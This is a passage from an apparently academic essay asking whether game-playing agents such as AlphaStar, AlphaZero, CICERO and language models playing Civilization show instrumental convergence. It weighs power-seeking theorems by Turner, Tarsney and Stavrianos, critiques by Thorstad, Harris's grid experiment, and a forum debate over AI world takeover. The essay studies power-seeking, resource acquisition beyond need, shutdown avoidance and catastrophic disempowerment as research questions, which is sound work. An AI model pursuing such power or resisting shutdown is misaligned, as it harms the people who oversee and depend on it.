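Winning was correlated with having more cities and fighting fewer wars, but the formula pools all the routes to victory. A separate result suggests that the routes differ. The game's own score, which counts cities, population and military strength among other things, predicted the winner poorly except when somebody won by domination. Players who win in other ways often do not lead on score, so having a large empire by this measure may matter less to them.

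### Told to expand

Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *CivBench*, a separate project with the same name, had language models play Civilization VI and control every unit and city themselves. The models won three of 23 games, all by science. Winning by science does not require taking anyone's cities, yet the models expanded steadily:

| Model | Cities at turn 50 | Cities at turn 100 |
|---|---|---|
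| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.83 | 4.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 4.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| Kimi-K2.5 (one game) | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Every model received a playbook that told it to expand. The playbook recommended four or five cities by turn 100 and warned that an empire with only three would struggle to catch up. It also advised the models to spend any gold above 500 that they had no plan for. The models did not always follow the playbook. For example, they checked every player's progress toward victory only every 30 to 75 turns, instead of every 20 as instructed. They may therefore have had reasons of their own to expand, but this can't be determined from the city counts. Andrews and colleagues also note that the models may have learned Civilization strategy from their training data, because players have published guides to the game for a decade.

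Four of the 23 games allowed only a military victory, which is close to the comparison needed. However, those games also used a different map and a higher difficulty, and the averages above appear to exclude them.

### The experiment nobody has reported

For each turn, Chen and colleagues logged every player's land, cities, gold and military strength, along with the type of victory each model was pursuing. Researchers could learn from these records, but simply comparing players by goal would be misleading. Most models switched goals when they were already doing badly, so if players pursuing culture have small empires, that might be why they turned to culture.

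A researcher could test how an assigned goal affects expansion by loading the same saved game many times, telling the model to pursue science in some copies and domination in others, and comparing the empires 50 turns later. The model also sets a weight for settling new cities, one of 34 such priorities. That weight is a better measure of the model's priorities than the land it ends up with, because the Vox Populi program decides where the settlers go.

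Language models would still be influenced by what they had read about Civilization. A stronger experiment would train agents from scratch, without human games. *Terra Nova* (2025), an analogue of the full game of Civilization V built for AI agents, provides a suitable setting. Training them may be difficult. According to Chen and colleagues, learning agents in CivRealm, an earlier project based on a remake of Civilization II, could not survive a full game. Like Greer's engine at shallow depth, they pursued the most immediate reward, building too many units to raise their score quickly and neglecting expansion.

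The agents should have goals unrelated to winning, land or gold, and the researchers should draw those goals at random from a long list written in advance. One agent might be rewarded for uncovering the whole map, another for keeping a certain valley free of buildings, and a third for accumulating a fixed amount of research. The game should also continue after a rival wins. If a win ended the game, every agent would have a reason to stop its rivals from winning, and victory would become a goal again, much as checkmate did in Greer's engine.

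When the goal is research, we can calculate how much expansion is enough. Suppose a city produces 10 units of research a turn, and founding a second city stops research for 10 turns but then adds 5 units a turn.

| Research required | Turns with one city | Turns with two cities |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 | 20 |
| 300 | 30 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 77 |

An agent rewarded for finishing quickly should found the second city only if it needs more than 300 units. If agents expanded only for the large target, they would have learned what a city is worth for the task. If they expanded for both targets, they would be acquiring more than the task needs, which is claim (c).

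Two further comparisons would help explain any expansion. In the first, extra cities would produce nothing, so agents that kept founding them would not be doing it for the output. In the second, rivals would never attack. An agent that wants only to explore may still need an army, and cities to support it, when its neighbors are aggressive, and self-play against other expanding agents would make those neighbors aggressive. If the exploring agents stopped taking land once their neighbors were peaceful, they had been taking it for defense. Claim (b), that agents acquire resources under almost any goal, would then hold only among rivals who might attack.

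## Whether acquisition counts as convergent when it is part of winning

Skeptics can accept everything the reports say about these agents and still deny that it supports instrumental convergence. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Convergence is a claim about agents with many unrelated final goals.
2. AlphaStar, OpenAI Five, CICERO and AlphaZero all have the same goal, which is to beat their rivals.
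3. The rules of their games make resources or territory necessary for beating a rival.
4. Therefore, these agents' acquisition of resources and territory is no evidence of convergence.

The skeptics' argument is against claim (b), that agents acquire resources under almost any goal. It does not affect claim (a), that a machine can learn to acquire resources without an evolved drive, because claim (a) does not cover other goals. AlphaZero learned from the results of its games to win pieces, which is enough to support claim (a) no matter how closely the rules of chess connect pieces with winning.

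### Many goals and many situations

Premise 1 leaves out the part of the thesis about situations. Bostrom defined a convergent instrumental value as one that helps "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Game agents have a narrow range of goals, but they face many situations. AlphaStar met hundreds of opponents with different plans of attack, and minerals were useful against nearly all of them. A rook helps a chess player attack, defend and win an endgame.

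A game can therefore show that a resource helps with many different tasks on the way to one goal. In an online discussion of how to measure power, one participant said that chess pieces near the center seem to give a player a kind of power because the player can respond to whatever the opponent does, but that the purpose is always to win. Skeptics are right that such evidence supports only the part of Bostrom's definition about situations.

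### One goal or four

Premise 2 is nearly true. The four rewards differed: CICERO's score counted the centers it held even without a victory, and OpenAI's reward included gold. But every agent did better by leaving its rivals worse off.

The four systems could support a narrower version of claim (b), that agents with rivals tend to acquire resources, but they can't show what agents without rivals would do. A defender of convergence could answer that checkmating a king, destroying a building and holding 18 provinces are different goals, so it is significant that agents pursuing them all gather something along the way. But in each case an opponent is trying to stop the agent, which could explain the gathering. A list of unrelated goals would also include some that nobody opposes, such as exploring an empty map.

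### Necessary or only useful

Premise 3 is true of Diplomacy, where a player needs 18 centers for an outright win, but it is too strong for the other games. Early AlphaStar agents favored quick rushes that needed only a small economy, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish after falling further behind in material.

The rules make resources useful in all four games, and skeptics could object to that instead. But the world outside the games also makes resources useful. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, has a use for money because computers cost money. A resource has instrumental value only because of how an agent's surroundings work, so this objection would rule out every possible case of convergence.

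A better reply is that people designed these games, unlike the physical world, around gathering and conquest. This is an objection to how researchers chose their examples, so it would not apply to an example chosen at random.

The rules also don't specify how much an agent should gather. A StarCraft II player needs some minerals, but can put 16 workers on a base or 24. The amount gathered can therefore be evidence for claim (c), that agents acquire more than the task requires, even if gathering itself is unsurprising.

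### Four relations between resource and goal

The table sorts the systems by how the resource was related to what the agent was trained or programmed to achieve.

| System | Relation between resource and goal | Human data | Acquisition beyond need |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Reward paid for gold directly | None for its play, though people chose the reward weights | Not measured, but the reward could encourage it |
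| CICERO | Score counted centers | Human games, and a penalty for unusual play | Not shown, since extra centers usually raised its score |
| AlphaStar | Only a means to the win | Human games, and a penalty for unusual play | Possible surplus workers, which may have paid for themselves |
| AlphaZero | Only a means to the win | None | None found, and it discarded queens in won positions when the rules let players take their own pieces |
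| King-advancing chess engine | A means to an unrelated aim, although checkmate still counted | None, but the engine did not learn | Not measured |

OpenAI Five is the weakest case for convergence because its reward is enough to explain why it gathered gold. CICERO is only a slightly stronger case. It had to learn which captures would last until the end of the game, but it did not have to discover that supply centers were worth having.

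AlphaStar and AlphaZero had to learn the value of their resources from wins and losses, although AlphaStar also had human examples. AlphaZero, which had no human examples, gave up resources most readily. This pattern is more consistent with valuing resources as a means to winning than with a general urge to acquire them.

Skeptics would find it much harder to dismiss a case in which a system learned by itself, had a goal unrelated to winning, and left a record of how much it gathered compared with how much it needed. No system in the table meets all three conditions. The king-advancing engine comes closest to having such a goal, but its programmer wrote that goal into an engine that could already search for captures.

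### The dispute over the prize

Participants in the forum thread about the $100 prize argued over whether agents like these counted as examples. The user who offered the prize had ruled out conquering the world in Civilization IV. Another participant asked what was wrong with that example, arguing that a theory should pass ordinary tests before surprising ones. This participant said that any agent trained on a game with resources would provide an ordinary test, and named AlphaStar as the first that came to mind.

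The prize-giver answered that taking over the world in Civilization was the intended result, not an unwanted side effect. The prize-giver's model case was an AI asked to duplicate a strawberry. The AI should produce the strawberry within a resource budget or say that it can't. It would fail if it conquered the world to do more research on strawberries.

The other participant replied that even the modest solution involves plenty of instrumental convergence, since the AI would need equipment, experiments and information. They said that asking for examples of convergence but accepting only takeovers was like asking for examples of cars but accepting only one model of Toyota. Someone else suggested a separate name for what the prize-giver wanted, such as "resource domination".

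They were arguing about different claims. Suppose 20 workers are enough to beat a StarCraft opponent every time. One agent builds 20 workers and wins. Another builds 60, takes every base on the map and then wins. Both gathered resources as a means to winning, so both are examples of convergent acquisition in the ordinary sense. Only the second did what the prize-giver was looking for, which is close to claim (c).

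AlphaStar is a fair example of an agent that gathers resources in order to win, apart from what it copied from people. It is a poor example of an agent that gathers more than it needs, because nobody has shown that it did. Skeptics are right that gathering in order to win is unsurprising, but that would not explain an agent that gathered three times what it needed.

The word "need" is also ambiguous, because what an agent needs depends on whether its goal is to do well enough or as well as possible. Suppose 20 workers win 95% of games and 60 workers win 96%. A person who asks for a win might be satisfied with 95%, but an agent trained only to win should build 60, because that gives it the highest chance of winning. Another participant in the thread made the same point about paperclips. If the task is to make as many as possible, turning the universe into paperclips is the best solution.

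Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by having AlphaStar play the bot that never acts. A small economy would be enough to win with near certainty, and because AlphaStar's reward was not discounted, a fast win would be worth no more than a slow one. If it still built as many workers as it does against strong players, it would be gathering more than it needed by either standard. This could be habit, since AlphaStar rarely met such weak opponents in the league. The result would still be a case of claim (c).

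### What randomly chosen goals would favor

Mathematical work on power-seeking takes up premise 1 directly, since it asks what agents with many different goals would do in the same surroundings. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V* is the most total reward an agent can collect starting from s, and γ is the discount for one step. E averages over randomly drawn rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

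Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to a corridor with one room, and the right door to a corridor with two. The agent can enter one room and must then stay there forever. Each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The left corridor's power is 1/2, the average reward of its only room. In the right corridor, the agent can choose the better of two rooms, which raises the average reward, and so the power, to 2/3.

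The theorems do not depend on that particular way of drawing rewards. If the three rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, four of the six ways to assign them to the rooms put the 0.9 behind the right door. Any three different numbers give the same result for the largest reward. If the agent cares little about delay, most ways of assigning the rewards therefore make the right door the better choice. Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for much larger environments with suitable symmetries.

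"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also considers a version of Pac-Man that keeps the maze and ghosts but replaces the score with other rewards. Touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Agents that maximize their long-run average reward will thus tend to avoid dying immediately, even though most of their rewards don't resemble Pac-Man's score. This answers the skeptics on survival because it separates the game's rules from the goal of winning.

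The result doesn't automatically extend to resources. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that the best policies tend to accumulate them, and they gave an example in which seeking power is a mistake for most goals. In it, one path leads to three possible end states and has a power of 3/4, while the other leads to only two of these and has a power of 2/3. The second path is still the best choice for two-thirds of randomly drawn rewards, because the first is a detour unless the agent wants the third end state. Building an economy can also be a detour when an immediate attack would have worked.

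### How the goals are chosen

In an invented building game, the share of agents that need more minerals depends heavily on how their goals are chosen. A player has ten empty plots and can put one building on each, so there are 1,024 possible arrangements. With enough minerals for two buildings, the player can produce only 56 of them. If each agent's goal is one arrangement picked at random, 94.5% of agents will need more minerals.

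Now suppose the agents care only about the number of buildings, and half want as many as possible while half want none. Gathering minerals then helps only half of them. The game is the same, but support for claim (b) has gone from overwhelming to evenly split.

Turner raised this issue in later work, noting that people usually reward agents for a few observable features and not for arbitrary states of the world. One example was StarCraft II agents rewarded for the resources they hold at the end of a game, with weights that can be positive or negative. In the discussion that followed, Turner thought an agent rewarded for ending with nothing could spend its starting minerals on units. A reader replied that with a much larger starting stock, the agent might first attack its opponent so that nobody could interfere with its spending. Whether such an agent would fight for control may therefore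 depend on how the game is set up.

Thorstad rejects this kind of counting altogether. In his example, designers replace an agent's shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. Designers could then make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about it.

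Thorstad expects defenders to reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike. He has some sympathy for this reply, but making it means giving up the counting argument. If adding thousands of similar states to Dreamland makes no difference to what an agent will do, then the number of states a living agent can reach is not much evidence of what it will do either.

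He also argues that training makes some goals much more likely than others, so an agent's actual goals are not a random draw. Similarly, a person who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her did not get those values by luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help. This objection also applies to game agents, because their designers chose the reward, and the agents acquired resources because that reward favored it. Turner has since become more critical too. In 2023 he added a note to the later work calling it practically irrelevant to alignment, partly because it treated the training reward as if it were the trained agent's goal.

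### When nobody can say which option gives more power

Tarsney assumes less about the agents' goals than Turner and colleagues do and gets a mixed result. He represents an agent's situation by the set of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one option lets the agent do everything another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the first. If that option also improves the agent's prospects in every direction, as more of an all-purpose resource might, almost every such agent will choose it and will make at least a small sacrifice to get it.

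Few real choices are like that, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proved that no ranking of options by power can cover every case and still predict what randomly drawn agents will tend to choose. For four possible outcomes, his proof compares two options. One lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table shows the best expected result for two kinds of agent, where a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0.

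| Option | Three outcomes are good | Only one outcome is good |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Favor one outcome | 5/6 | 1/2 |

Which option gives more power depends on the kind of agent choosing. An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers to make the one good outcome more likely.

A Diplomacy player who mainly wants to survive would want the power to prevent elimination, while one who cares only about an outright win would want the power to attack. They might want different provinces, or none at all. A large empire helps with both aims in many positions, but it can also unite the other players against its owner, and drawbacks like this make options hard to rank.

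Near-absolute power is easier to compare with other options because it would let an agent bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents, unless their prospects are already very good without it. AlphaZero's won positions in Self-capture chess, where players can take their own pieces, fit this exception. More power could hardly have improved its prospects, and it sometimes captured its own queen. In an even match, neither side starts with a good chance of near-absolute power, so strategy games mostly test agents in the conditions where Tarsney thinks the thesis is least predictive.

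### From useful to pursued

Thorstad distinguishes three claims: *Goal Realization*, that things such as power are useful for many goals; *Goal Pursuit*, that many agents are likely to pursue them; and *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, that agents would go as far as disempowering humanity. Bostrom's definition moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad thinks that step needs its own argument.

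Evidence from games is most useful for showing whether agents come to pursue resources that would help them. AlphaZero began with random play and learned to pursue material because it helped. By contrast, many of the language models that played Diplomacy mostly held their positions until they received new instructions to attack, even though captures would have helped them.

Skill may account for the difference. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go to either of two places. One has more options, but almost all the actions there lead to the same result. The agent would probably never find the rare exceptions, so the place with fewer options gives it more power in practice. A new base in StarCraft II may be worth little to a beginner for the same reason.

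These game-playing systems cannot engage in Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since conquering the whole board in Diplomacy harms nobody. Thorstad does describe an agent that trained where trees were plentiful, learned to chop them as fast as possible, and then cut down the forest in new surroundings. But he notes that many examples of this sort rely on very simple systems, and he doubts that training on a broad range of human text would produce the same mistake.

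### What rivalry adds

A game is *zero-sum* if the players' rewards always add up to zero, and *constant-sum* if they always add up to the same number. Chess is zero-sum when a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. CICERO's league was constant-sum because the seven scores added up to 100%. OpenAI made its shaped reward zero-sum by subtracting the enemy team's average reward.

Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends Turner's definition of power to games with several players. A player's power is the most reward the player could expect, averaged over possible goals, if the others kept their current strategies. Stavrianos proved that in a constant-sum game, the players' powers add up to at least the constant, and to exactly the constant only when every player is playing a best response to the others.

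A simple guessing game shows why. Two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Strategies | Power of the player who wants a match | Power of the other player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The matcher always chooses heads, the other at random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both choose at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

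When both players always choose heads, each could win every time against the other's current strategy. As they improve, they stop giving each other these chances, and their total power falls to zero. Similarly, two beginners at chess each have the power to win, because a perfect player could beat either of them. One reader thought the theorem only restated the obvious point that better play leaves opponents less room to get what they want. Turner, who had supervised the work, replied that proving it was not obvious, and that the first guess had been that total power would always stay constant.

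The theorem also shows why zero-sum games are a poor test of claim (b). In chess, each player has only one goal, so a player's power in this sense is the best result available against the opponent's strategy, and seeking more power is the same as trying to win.

Taking an opponent's resources, unlike reducing the opponent's chance of winning, does not by definition help a chess player. Capturing a piece, for example, can expose the player's own king.

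In games with more than two players, a rival's losses can lower a player's own score. In the scoring example from CICERO's league, the leader has 10 centers and scores 42.7%, and the second player has 8. If the second player takes a center from a player with three, the leader's score falls to 40.7%, although the leader still has all 10 centers. CICERO therefore had to learn which rivals to weaken.

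Competition also affects how many resources an agent needs. A runner who races alone with no deadline needs no coins, but against an opponent, the right number depends on how many the opponent takes. Self-play against increasingly strong copies can keep raising the amount an agent needs, so its demand for resources may look unlimited even when it takes only enough to compete.

Stavrianos suspected that power is not scarce in games where all players receive the same reward. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, places these games and constant-sum games at opposite ends of a scale. OpenAI Five combined both kinds of relationship, since full team spirit gave its five heroes identical rewards while the enemy's gains still counted against them. How an agent treats another's resources can therefore depend on how their rewards are related, even within a single game.

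### Agents with unrelated goals

Most pairs of agents outside games are neither perfect rivals nor perfect partners, so the case in between matters more for claim (b). Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, studied it with two simulated agents on a nine-square grid. One stood for a human and the other for an AI that learns much faster. Harris drew their goals at random and independently of each other. The human agent learned first, while the AI moved at random. The AI then learned the best response to the human agent's fixed policy.

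Positions that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less, with a correlation of about −0.5. The conflict over power disappeared only once the correlation between the agents' goals reached about 0.2. Harris concluded that agents whose final goals don't compete still tend to become "emergently competitive", and called the result direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. The effect grew stronger in a later experiment, when Harris stopped the agents from standing on the same square.

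This is better evidence for claim (b) than a match between rivals, because nobody told the agents to beat each other. However, Harris gave each agent a random reward for every combination of the two agents' positions, so each agent's reward depended on where the other stood, and the AI could lower the human agent's reward just by moving. The agents would have had no conflict if each one's reward had depended only on its own square and they could pass through each other.

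*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a conceptual paper on AI alignment, objects more broadly that experiments such as Harris's and the hide-and-seek study may create the conditions for the zero-sum competition they report. On this view, the experiments show only that convergence can lead to conflict in particular settings.

In the post *lower stakes alignment scenario*, Turner imagines an AI confined to one half of the universe while all the people live in the other. The AI might still have bad goals, but seeking power over people would not help it achieve them, so the danger depends on the agent's surroundings as well as its goals. Tarsney gives an example of power without rivalry, in which friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested. Each has complete power over the toppings without having to take it from anyone else.

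### Games chosen for their economies

Whether these games provide evidence for convergence, which the skeptical argument denies, depends on how researchers chose them. Suppose we are unsure whether resources help with nine goals in ten or only one in ten. If researchers pick a goal at random and the agent gathers resources, that result is nine times as likely in the first case as in the second, so it is strong evidence that resources help with most goals. If they pick a game because it has an economy, the agent will probably gather resources in either case, so we learn almost nothing about other goals.

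The choice of these four games is much closer to the second kind. StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy are all built around gaining strength during play, and people who want to test long-term planning have good reason to choose them. A hundred more such games would add little support for claim (b), even if the agents gathered resources in every one.

This problem is smaller in chess because players start with all their pieces and mostly lose them. Losing chess would be an even better test because a player wins by getting rid of every piece, which makes resources a burden. One forum participant recalled reading that good players begin it with ordinary-looking moves. Researchers could train an agent on losing chess by AlphaZero's method and see whether it protects its pieces or their mobility early in the game, before giving them away. If it did, the rule for winning could not directly explain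 that behavior. The agent would still have an opponent, so the result would not show what agents do when nobody opposes them.
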